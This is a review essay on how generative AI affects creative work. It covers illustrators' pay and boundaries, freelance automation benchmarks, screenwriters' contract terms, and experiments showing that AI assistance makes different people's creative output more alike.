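| Moral or legal responsibility | A painter asks what he still owns if somebody trains a system on his work |
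| Economic value | The concept artist makes many more drawings, each worth less |
| Peer legitimacy | Friends argue over whether a real artist may use AI at all |

The idea is useful because it lets a painter accept AI for one task and refuse it for another. The professional who drew the faces herself said that otherwise she would feel she was "approving someone else's work instead of drawing". She was choosing which part of the picture to shape by her own reasons, much as a painter following Cao's account of creative control would do.

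A painter working for a client can limit her use of AI only as far as the client will tolerate. The hobbyist with the four-step method did no formal client work, so nobody could tell her that the hand-drawn sketch took too long. Meng and colleagues found that commercial work appeared to push professionals to use AI earlier or more often, despite their doubts, while hobbyists had more freedom to refuse. They suggest that software could let artists lock a layer as human-only. This would be useful, but an employer could still order an artist to unlock the layer.

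Professionals and hobbyists had access to similar technology, so the difference between them supports the view that tool design alone doesn't determine how the tools are used. It is far from proof, because the sample was small and self-selected, and people who paint for a living differ from hobbyists in other ways. The reports about pay are personal accounts, some of them second-hand, and a weak games market could produce the same complaints. The study is much better evidence of how people's boundaries change than of how much AI has reduced wages.

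### What clients can now get without a freelancer

Brynjolfsson's argument depends partly on how much paid work a machine can do alone. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measured this with 240 freelance projects, most of which they bought from professionals on Upwork. Each project included a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

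The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Creative work in the index includes game development, product design, architecture, animation, audio and video production, and making logos and advertisements. The index also includes data analysis and other work that few people would call creative. The researchers excluded jobs that require physical presence, such as local photography, and jobs that involve dealing with a client or working in a team.

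Three people compared each AI result with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2 per cent, so it tended to succeed on cheaper jobs. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of AI results and missing or incomplete work in 35.7 per cent. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client had ordered, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes were mostly on creative jobs, including making sound effects for a retro game, separating vocals from accompaniment, and designing logos.

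Scores were much higher by November 2026, when Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 run at high effort and about 21 per cent each for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each score is an average across trades, so the score for an architect's work may be very different from the score for a sound editor's.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still take a lot of work from freelancers. Suppose a client pays $10 to try an agent on a $200 job and hires a freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the expected cost is 10 + 0.587 × 200, or about $127. Ignoring the time spent checking, the client would save money by hiring the freelancer first only if she charged less than about $24. Real clients also have to judge the result without a professional's version to compare it with, and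 a failed attempt may make them miss a deadline. Still, because trying the agent first can save money, the freelancer's bargaining position can weaken well before AI does most jobs reliably.

The index is less informative about framing, because in every project somebody had already decided what the work was for and written a brief with enough information to finish it. A designer who persuades a club to give up its smoky basement for a swimming pool does part of her job before such a brief exists. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that even an AI with a perfect score might do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out.

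### Could cheaper work mean more work?

An obvious objection is that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Brynjolfsson himself gives the example of jet engines, which greatly increased the number of passenger-miles each pilot could fly. Demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He adds that this pattern isn't guaranteed to continue.

The Chinese illustrator went from one drawing a week to at least fifteen, assuming a five-day week. At that pace, her clients would have to buy fifteen times as many drawings to keep the same number of illustrators busy. They did want more from her, but much of it was extra options and revisions that she says brought her little extra money.

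The pilots also had an advantage that illustrators lack, because more flights required more pilots, while more posters don't necessarily require more designers. The coffee-shop owner who made his own posters with a generator increased the supply of posters without hiring anyone. He benefits, and some people in his position would never have hired a designer anyway. The generator makes it easier to make posters, but not necessarily to start a paid career making them.

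Evidence from freelance markets is mixed but more worrying than the jet-engine example. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for image-creation jobs on a large freelance platform fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual work. The remaining automatable jobs were more complex and paid more, so some freelancers may have done well. These results come from early tools, and a fall in postings on one platform doesn't measure employment across a whole trade.

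Cheap production may create kinds of creative work that don't exist yet. Brynjolfsson cites research showing that about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. But those occupations took decades to appear, which is too slow to help an illustrator who has lost commissions and needs work this year.

### Counting augmentation in conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies what people do in conversations with the company's Claude models. The original paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, divides conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation. In directive use, someone hands over a task with little further interaction, and in a feedback loop, they mainly pass back errors until the task is done. The other three, which count as augmentation, are working on a task with Claude over several turns,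 learning about something, and asking Claude to check one's own work.

In that first paper, 57 per cent of conversations were augmentation and 43 per cent automation. A follow-up in March 2025 found that tasks associated with copywriters and editors had the most back-and-forth revision, while translation tasks were among the most directive. By November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations were augmentation and 45 per cent automation. These figures cover only Claude, so they exclude, for example, an illustrator's use of another company's image generator.

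The classification describes how a conversation proceeds, which is a poor guide to who made the decisions. Someone who types "make it moodier" twelve times and accepts the twelfth version looks augmented, while an art director who settles every detail beforehand and sends one long instruction looks automated, though she has decided far more. A transcript also can't show whether the user's employer ordered her to use the model, or whether colleagues lost their jobs because she did. On the day her client asked for five more free revisions, the concept artist in China could have had a collaborative conversation with an AI.

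### Writing the terms into a contract

People can use a tool without accepting the terms on which it was introduced. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) contrasts an Adobe survey, in which 86 per cent of creators used generative AI, with a UK government consultation on copyright. Among people who replied through the consultation's online form, 88 per cent wanted AI companies to license creative work in all cases, and only 3 per cent supported the government's preferred opt-out system. Adobe sells AI tools, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a consultation, so neither the survey nor the consultation drew on a fair sample of creative workers, but their findings are compatible.

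Workers with enough bargaining power can negotiate some of the terms. Screenwriters did so in 2023, when the Writers Guild of America, their union, struck for almost five months. The contract that followed ran until 1 May 2026 and dealt with AI in several ways:

- AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not treat its output as source material. This stopped a studio from generating a rough script and then paying a writer the lower rate for adapting it.
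- A writer could choose to use AI if the company consented, but the company could not require it.
- The company had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated.
- The union reserved the right to argue that training AI on writers' work was prohibited.

These clauses let writers decide whether to use the tool at all, a choice that most of the Chinese professionals seem to have lost. They also protected pay directly, which good interface design can't do. The contract didn't ban AI or guarantee that studios would commission as many scripts as before, and it left the dispute over training unresolved.

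A freelance illustrator usually negotiates alone, so she can ask for similar terms but has little leverage over a client. Even a right to refuse AI has limits. Nobody had to order the painter in the group chat to use it, because he could already see how quickly his colleagues were finishing their drafts.

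## Whether AI assistance makes different people's work more alike

Suppose forty designers, working separately, each use the same image generator to make a poster for a jazz trio, and thirty of the posters show a smoky blue basement. If only ten of the designers would have drawn a basement without the generator, then it changed the setting of at least twenty posters. Each designer picked her own poster, so she may still be happy with it and believe she chose the setting herself.

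Chiang argues that a program fills in whatever its user leaves open. If it fills the gaps in much the same way for everybody, their work should become more alike. But people who see the system as a partner expect it to suggest things a designer wouldn't have thought of, which ought to make posters more varied.

Defenders of the tools can reply that people often choose freely and still reach similar results, as Newton and Leibniz did when they developed calculus independently. Variety doesn't prove agency either, since a program that picked settings at random would produce forty very different posters without anyone choosing the settings.

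Similarity alone is weak evidence about people's agency. The evidence is stronger if people who use the system produce more similar work than comparable people who don't, and if their work resembles what the system suggested. Even then, they might have good reasons for taking the suggestions, so it also helps to know whether they depart from them when they have a reason to make something different.

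### Turning texts into vectors

Researchers usually measure similarity by having a language model convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers also called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three product ideas for students. The vectors for an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop stand are close together, while the vector for a strap that attaches water bottles to backpacks is far from both.

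Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. For example, three poster ideas could have the vectors A = (4, 3), B = (3, 4) and C = (0, 5), each of length 5.

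| Pair | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 25 | 0.96 |
| A and C | (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) ÷ 25 | 0.60 |
| B and C | (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) ÷ 25 | 0.80 |

The average similarity across pairs is 0.79. Some researchers instead compare each work with the average of all the others. For example, the average of B and C is (1.5, 4.5), and A's similarity to it is 0.82. Doing this for all three ideas gives a mean of 0.84, so scores from the two methods aren't interchangeable.

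If C's designer takes up a suggestion from the generator and her idea moves to (3, 4), the same as B, the average across pairs rises to 0.97. It would rise by the same amount if she had thought of the new idea without the generator.

### Stories written with GPT-4's ideas

The best-known early experiment is from Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI. Another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Writers could read the ideas but not paste them into their stories. About 88 per cent of those with access asked for at least one idea.

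Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. "Usefulness" meant that a story suited its audience and might become a publishable book.

| Change compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
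| Similarity to an AI idea, on the same scale | +4.3 points | +4.1 points |

The increase of 0.87 points is about 11 per cent of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which spanned only 8.1 points. The last row matters more for agency. Doshi and Hauser compared each helped writer's story with the first idea that writer had seen, and each unaided story with a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. The topic therefore can't explain the difference, and the helped writers seem to have followed their suggestions to some extent. Writers who could see five ideas converged nearly as much as those limited to one.

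The gains went mostly to people who scored poorly on a word-association test of creativity. With five ideas available, their stories rose by about 11 per cent in both novelty and usefulness, while the most creative writers gained very little. The participants were ordinary survey takers with no reward for standing out, and they couldn't write their own prompts or reply to the model. Results might be quite different for a novelist who works back and forth with a chatbot for a month.

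*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with instructions such as "Turn it upside down". The 33 people in the analysis used both tools for tasks such as listing ways to improve a stuffed toy or consequences of a fog that hid everything but people's feet. Their ideas were closer to the group's average with ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than with the cards (0.28). But each person's own list was about as varied with either tool.

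This suggests that ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different people rather than confining each person to one line of thought. People could see when their own lists were getting repetitive, but they couldn't see anyone else's.

### Pooling the evidence

Two meta-analyses from 2026 find more similarity when AI is used, but they compare different things. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with AI to people working without it. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted work is closer to the rest of its group than about 63 per cent of unassisted works are to theirs.

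Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the increase in similarity was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. The increase also appeared when essays and artworks from before and after the tools spread were compared, and in new tasks that people did after they had stopped using AI. Both of these findings rest on few studies, and the evidence is mostly about text.

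Terwiesch and colleagues, by contrast, largely compared ideas from AI with ideas from people. They started with 200 product ideas that MBA students produced for a course in 2021, then used GPT-4 to generate another 200 for the same brief, a product for college students costing $50 or less. College-age raters preferred the AI's ideas, which made up 35 of the 40 rated highest. But the AI's ideas were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 from a plain prompt and 0.43 when the prompt included good past ideas, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. Rewriting all 400 ideas in a common style left 80 to 90 per cent of the gap, so most of it came from the ideas and not the wording.

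They then added data from three earlier studies, for a total of five datasets. The AI-generated ideas came mostly from GPT-4, though one dataset used GPT-3. The pooled difference in cosine similarity was 0.090, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.038 to 0.142. The direction is clear, but individual comparisons ranged from about 0.02 to 0.39, so 0.090 is not a reliable prediction for a new task.

That figure also does not estimate how much assistance changes people's work. People guided the AI in one of the earlier studies, but the analysis mostly describes what a model offers before anyone has rejected or rewritten it. A designer can use AI without adopting its suggestions, for example by looking at ten suggested basements and then drawing a swimming pool.

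One of their follow-up tests suggests that the ideas separate users get may be even more alike than the comparisons imply. They scored diversity as 1 minus average similarity. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it produced ideas in batches of 100, but only 0.452 when it produced one idea in each of many separate sessions. Within a batch, the model can avoid repeating itself, but it can't do this across different users' sessions because no session has a record of the others.

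Other tests show why diversity is a poor measure of agency. Terwiesch and colleagues raised GPT-4o's diversity score to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773, by adding random personas to the prompt, such as a nursing student who works nights. When students supplied the problems and GPT-4o the solutions, the score was slightly lower, at 0.739, but only this second method let a person decide what the product was for. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) examines that division of labour more directly by placing a person at different stages of a mostly automated story-writing process.

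### Rewarding people for being different

If people's work converges only because they have no reason to stand out, rewarding originality should make it more varied. Jo and Raghavan tested this with two randomised trials in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026). In the first, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, and in the second, 400 people wrote short sales pitches for a digital camera. In each trial, half the participants could chat freely with GPT-5 mini while writing. Half of those with AI and half of those without competed for bonuses for the most original work, while the rest could earn bonuses for technical quality.

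Jo and Raghavan found that AI assistance made people's work more alike. They compared finished pieces using seven embedding models, in both trials and under both kinds of reward, and the assisted pieces were significantly more similar than the unassisted ones in 19 of the 28 comparisons. However, the AI's first full drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to each other than the pieces people submitted. Many of the story drafts opened with "I woke up", and people revised them heavily.

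In the camera trial, assisted writers competing on originality produced more varied pitches than those working for quality, on six of the seven embedding measures. The story trial's results were mostly similar, but it was too small to be conclusive. The originality reward didn't make assisted writers' work as varied as that of people working alone in either trial, and it slightly lowered technical quality.

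The writers competing on originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text, so people can resist a model's suggestions when they have a reason to. This counts against the idea that the system simply chooses for them. However, only the originality bonus was competitive, so some of its effect may have come from competition. In the story trial, the writers who copied least produced stories about as varied as those written without AI, although these writers may have been more independent to begin with.

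The results for heavy copiers are more troubling, because their work was the most alike, yet many of them said that they had stayed in control and expressed their own voice. They may have liked what they copied, but we would also expect this result if the system were supplying choices that people took to be their own. People with more experience of AI also copied more.

Changing the wording of a draft may help create that impression. In the story trial, the final assisted pieces shared about as much exact wording with one another as the unassisted pieces did, but they were more alike on most of the embedding measures. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models more generally make the wording of texts more varied while making their ideas more alike.

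### Predicting the loss before release

Experiments with people are slow, and a company may have replaced its model by the time the results appear. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a test that developers could run before release. They collect unaided human answers to a task, generate 50 answers from the model with matching instructions, and measure the average similarity within each set.

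Call the human average H and the model's average A. Their main measure rescales cosine similarity so that vectors at right angles score 0.5. They then calculate two numbers:

- Excess crowding is A − H, or zero if the model's answers are no more alike than people's.
- The diversity ratio is (1 − A) ÷ (1 − H). A ratio of 1 or more means the model adds no crowding beyond what people produce by themselves.

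For smartphone slogans, GPT-5.4 had an excess of 0.331 and a ratio of 0.179, which imply that H was about 0.597 and A about 0.928 (0.928 − 0.597 = 0.331 and 0.072 ÷ 0.403 = 0.179). The human baseline matters because slogans of six words or fewer are bound to overlap somewhat even without the model.

Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects. With ordinary prompts, all nine combinations of model and task had ratios below 1, but how far below depended heavily on the measure. For unusual uses, Claude's ratio was 0.309 when they measured general similarity of meaning and 0.715 when they counted only how often two answers proposed the same use.

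They also estimate that when X other people use the same model, a user loses a share of the value of being distinctive equal to 1 − e^(−X × excess). With GPT-5.4's excess for slogans, that share is 28 per cent if one other person uses the model and 96 per cent if ten do. But the formula treats excess similarity as the chance of two works clashing, which it isn't, so these percentages only illustrate how crowding might build up. It also leaves out editing, which made a large difference in Jo and Raghavan's trials. The test is most useful for comparing models and prompts before spending money on a study with people.

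### Do newer models help?

Terwiesch and colleagues ran their product brief on models from several companies, with the following diversity scores.

| Source of ideas | Release date | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Students | – | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, mixed | – | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | March 2023 | 0.585 |
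| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

Most later models did better than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini did worse than a model almost two years older because it kept proposing desk organisers. Azad and Baten's more recent models also fell short of people. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories and found that the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic plot. Making the models' word choices more random, or telling them what to avoid, didn't meaningfully fix this.

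Newer models have therefore narrowed the gap on some tasks without closing it, at least with ordinary prompts. Personas can help a great deal, raising GPT-5.4's ratio for slogans from 0.179 to 0.928. Using different companies' models might also help, since the mixed pool in the table nearly matched the students. However, Dolan describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which the answers of 22 chatbots were more alike than those of 102 people, so switching products may not make a designer's work much different from her competitors'.

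Part of the cause may be the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays became more alike when people wrote with an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, but not when they used the original model. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also links this later stage of training to less variety in AI fiction.

### Why each work can improve while the whole narrows

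AI assistance can improve each person's work while making different people's work more alike. If forty designers use the same AI-generated swimming pool in their posters, and it is better than what each would have drawn, every poster improves but all forty share one idea. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to take the help while the loss of variety affects everyone.

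Suggestions that look finished may also make people's ideas more alike. Anderson and colleagues had thought the cards might produce more similarity than ChatGPT, because the deck is small and never changes. To explain why they did not, the researchers suggest that people had to work out what "Turn it upside down" meant for a stuffed toy, and so contributed more of their own thinking. ChatGPT's replies were already usable ideas. On average, people assigned themselves 48 per cent of the responsibility for ideas they produced with ChatGPT, compared with 64 per cent for those they produced with the cards.

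In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda (2026) offers a broader explanation based on metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. She argues that routine use of AI strengthens some metacognitive skills and leaves others unpractised.

| Skill | What it means for the poster designer | Expected effect of routine AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Forming an intention | Deciding that the trio should look dangerous | Often skipped |
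| Planning exploration | Considering several settings before picking one | Reduced |
| Modelling the partner | Learning which prompts work | Strengthened |
| Surface control | Adjusting colours and regenerating images | Strengthened |
| Judging originality | Asking whether other designers would get the same poster | Poorly supported |
| Reflecting afterwards | Working out what to do differently next time | Often skipped |

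Mikeda accepts that models return typical answers because of their training data, but says this can't explain why people fail to notice and steer away from them. Anderson and colleagues' simpler explanation is that people can't see what everyone else is getting. Jo and Raghavan's finding that experienced users copied more fits Mikeda's account, but their results also show that some people can avoid generic text when a bonus depends on it.

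She presents her account as a theory, and it relies on the claim that users feel more creative with AI, which two of her main sources don't support. Doshi and Hauser's writers rated their own stories no higher with AI help than without it. Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the cards on the Creativity Support Index, and the most common comment was that the cards were harder to use but more rewarding.

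Mikeda and Anderson and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which is to show users how typical their results are. A designer who learns that the generator has given thirty other people a smoky basement could ask for something else, or keep hers because the trio plays in one. If she kept it, her poster would be just as similar to the others, but she would have chosen the basement knowing how common it was.

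## Which stage of the work the person keeps

A designer who learns how common her smoky basement setting is can change it only if she still has a say in it, which depends on how she and the software divide the work. She might write the plan and have the generator make the picture, or take the generator's idea and draw the picture herself. Researchers have recently begun to compare these arrangements in experiments.

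The main views lead to different predictions. Shneiderman thought the purpose and ideas come from the person, so on his view AI would do much more harm when it supplies the ideas than when it helps polish the work. People who see AI as a partner expect the form of the exchange to matter more than the stage, because a good question can help at any point. Defenders of delegation expect little loss as long as the person sets the plan, even if software produces every word.

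Most of the experiments measure the quality of the results and how much they vary between people. Neither measures creative agency, but both are relevant to it, because any decision that shaped the finished work must have made a difference to the result.

### One person in a chain of AI agents

The most direct test comes from *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, in which Li, Hu and colleagues split the writing of a very short story into six stages: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. Each contributor saw the writing prompt and the work from the previous stage. Some stories had a different person at each stage, and others had a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. In the rest, people took only one role, as planner, writer, reviewer or reviser, and GPT-4 Turbo did everything else.

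In total, 333 people contributed to 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written them. All-AI stories averaged 5.10 and all-human stories 4.35, but the AI's stories were much more alike. In two separate AI chains, a researcher treated a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. In one human chain, the writer ignored the plan and described a young man sleeping on a bench, and the next person turned him into an AI waking up for the first time.

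| Who took part | Human turns per chain | Complete chains | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0 | 24 | 0.19 |
| Human reviewer | 2 | 24 | 0.214 |
| Human writer | 1 | 22 | 0.278 |
| Human planner | 1 | 24 | 0.358 |
| Human reviser | 2 | 22 | 0.401 |
| Humans only | 6 | 21 | 0.53 |

A single human plan therefore recovered roughly half of the diversity that the all-AI chains lacked. The researchers also report Cliff's delta, the chance that a random story from one group scores higher than a random story from another, minus the chance that it scores lower. It was between 0.9 and 1 for stories with a human planner, writer or reviser compared with all-AI stories, so almost every story with one of these human contributions was more distinctive than almost every all-AI story.

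First drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had written the plan or the draft itself. Two rounds of AI revision then reduced the diversity of both, but the reduction was nearly twice as large for the human drafts. This may be because the AI agents mostly reworded and elaborated what they received, whereas people more often cut parts of the plot or changed the role those parts played in the story. An unusual plot could therefore survive AI revision better than an unusual way of telling it.

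Human reviewers had almost no effect on diversity, and Li, Hu and colleagues say that revisers barely took the reviewers' advice. Yet reviewers rated their own creative contribution about as highly as people in the other roles did, though they enjoyed the work less than writers (delta = 0.52). These results suggest that designers can't assume people have control over the work just because a tool lets them comment on it.

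The evidence on creativity is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that human planning preserved AI-level creativity and human revision reduced it. Of the four mixed groups, stories with human revisers had the lowest average creativity (4.54) and those with human reviewers had the highest (5.33). But after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the mixed groups differed significantly from the all-AI chains, and stories from human plans didn't differ significantly from all-human stories either. Each group had 21 to 24 complete chains, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in creativity from human planning, and the lower average with human revision could be partly due to chance.

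The roles also differed in more than their stage in the process, since revisers had two turns and final say over the text, while planners had one turn and could not correct what followed. Neither the writers nor the raters were experts, so a novelist's revisions might well raise creativity.

The researchers discarded 40 of the 467 stories they collected, partly because a story about a dragon and a world without pain kept appearing among the supposedly human-written ones. They reasonably suspected an outside source, but removing near-duplicates also makes the human work look more varied.

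### Supplying the idea or the wording

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, separated ideas from wording more sharply. They asked 644 people to complete the sentences "It feels like..." and "This is because..." for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a very messy room. One group worked alone. A second group received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could adopt, adapt or ignore. People in the third group wrote their own metaphor, then received five possible explanations of it.

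Dong and Yakura measured how closely each metaphor resembled the average of the others in its group. For native English speakers, AI ideas raised similarity by 0.036 (p < 0.001), from 0.421 to 0.457. AI help with the explanation raised it by only 0.007, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.516). They conclude that people should supply the ideas and let AI refine the expression.

That conclusion needs some care because people in the third group wrote their metaphors before the AI offered anything, so there was little reason to expect those metaphors to converge. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, similarity rose by 0.046 with AI explanations and by 0.028 with AI ideas, and the two increases did not differ significantly. So the writing became more alike in whichever part the AI had helped to write. This supports the claim that people who write the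 idea first can keep it distinctive, but it doesn't show that AI wording is harmless.

The experiment also showed that writers face the conflict between individual and collective interests that Doshi and Hauser described as a social dilemma. Another 351 people rated the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100. AI ideas raised ratings for aptness and explanation by 3.1 points for native speakers and 3.7 for non-native speakers, and ratings for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points for native speakers.

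This conflict is milder for native speakers. AI explanations raised the ratings of their metaphors by 3.2 points for aptness and explanation, about as much as AI ideas did, and by 2.9 points for novelty and surprise. Non-native speakers gained nothing detectable from AI explanations, so they had more reason to take the ideas. Their unaided metaphors were also the most varied. Among non-native speakers, AI ideas raised ratings for novelty and surprise only near the bottom of the range, so they did less for the best work.

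### Who writes the final version

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly opposite result. The researchers compared people who wrote from AI ideas with people who gave their ideas to an AI and let it write. For each arrangement, they collected 50 scientific hypotheses and 50 stories of three to five sentences.

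When one AI model supplied the ideas and people did the writing, hypotheses were more varied than when people wrote alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Both were less varied when the roles were reversed, with people supplying the ideas and the AI writing, even though people could revise their ideas and ask for a new draft. This is evidence against Dong and Yakura's advice to "keep humans upstream", and against the expectation that a person's plan is enough to keep the work distinctive.

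The two experiments may have had different results because the AI's ideas were more finished in one than in the other. A metaphor is only a few words long, so someone who accepts one has little left to invent. Someone given an idea for a hypothesis or story still has to work out the details, and different people may do so differently. Anderson and colleagues suggested something similar about their deck of cards, since people had to interpret an instruction before they could use it. But the experiments also used different models, tasks and ways of measuring similarity, and nobody has varied the completeness of the ideas while holding the rest constant.

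People's phrasing may also account for some of the extra variety. Nguyen and colleagues used embeddings that represent a whole text, so two people's texts could look fairly different even if they developed the same idea in different words. Variety in phrasing might matter a lot in fiction but hardly at all in a scientific hypothesis.

The choice of AI also affects diversity. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their tests with an assistant that drew on five models and many personas, diversity rose in most arrangements. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that personas helped. When they repeatedly asked a model for bolder product ideas, it kept suggesting the same supposedly novel features, such as scents. Some of the sameness therefore comes from relying on one model in one way, whichever stage the person keeps.

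### Seeing an AI example first

An early AI idea could limit a person even if she means to improve on it. Design researchers call this fixation. After seeing an example, designers tend to reproduce its features, even when told not to. *FocusGen* (2026) and *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) both cite an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people who used AI-generated images fixated more than people who didn't, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Some of those who used AI appeared to shift their fixation from the original example to the AI's images.

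People may not notice this happening, or may not mind. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) cites another study in which people rated AI images as more inspiring, enjoyable and useful than ordinary image search. Both findings could be true of the same designer, since a picture of a smoky basement might make a poster much easier to start but also make it much harder to think of a different setting, such as a swimming pool.

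*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests using AI to make variants of a successful design that keep its core and change its surface. A designer who saw the same composition in ten styles might learn from the composition without copying the style. That could work for surface features, but if all ten variants shared a core feature, such as a basement, she would still have it in mind.

The obvious remedy is to think before consulting the AI. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers who consulted a language model before forming their own ideas converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not.

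Their own experiment shows that bringing in AI after the search for ideas can also be too late. They gave 148 teams of three students a design task, such as combining a backpack with a pet accessory. Teams spent 15 minutes looking for ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing them, and 10 minutes checking the result. Some teams had an AI assistant only during the search, and others only during selection.

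| | No AI | AI during search | AI during selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, as experts rated it | 4.39 | 4.88 | 4.52 |
| Ideas on paper when the search ended | 3.9 | 19.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of final text traceable to the search stage | 22% | 71% | 5% |

Teams with early access to AI wrote down an average of only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI, yet experts preferred the early-access teams' products. This fits poorly with the prediction that AI ideas do harm. The early-access teams generated fewer ideas themselves but still had to judge them, since they had to cut about twenty ideas to about three proposals.

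Teams that got the assistant late seem to have lost more of both. They were told to choose among the ideas they already had, but they asked for new ones in 29 per cent of their requests, and very little of their earlier work reached the final text. Late AI ideas were also more likely to enter the submission without ever appearing in the team's chat, where teammates could have judged them.

The comparison is imperfect because Huang and colleagues had the assistant generate ideas during the search stage and refine them during selection, so the two groups used slightly different tools. Teams also knew that the number of proposals would count a little towards their score, which gave them a reason to add late ideas without much scrutiny. And a high creativity rating doesn't mean a team's reasons shaped the product.

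Together with Qin's result, the experiment suggests that people should think alone first, consult the AI while they can still change course, and only then choose. Huang and colleagues didn't test that sequence, because teams with early access had the assistant from the first minute.

### Questions and suggestions

If the partner view is right, both what the AI does and when it does it should matter. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Partnering with Generative AI* by asking 486 people to find new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers.

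In the question mode, GPT-4.1 offered facts about the parts and analogies from other fields, then asked about the person's chosen idea. The suggestion mode offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop one, and the person did the rewriting. In the model-led mode, people typed an idea of at most ten words and the AI turned it into a full proposal, which they could edit. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot or worked alone. Experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas.

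| What the AI did | Idea quality | Diversity | Mental workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |
| Chatted normally | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
| Nothing | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |

Questions and rewriting significantly improved quality compared with no AI, while suggestions and the ordinary chatbot did not. Questions led to more varied ideas than rewriting did, and people felt more ownership of the result, though they had to work harder.

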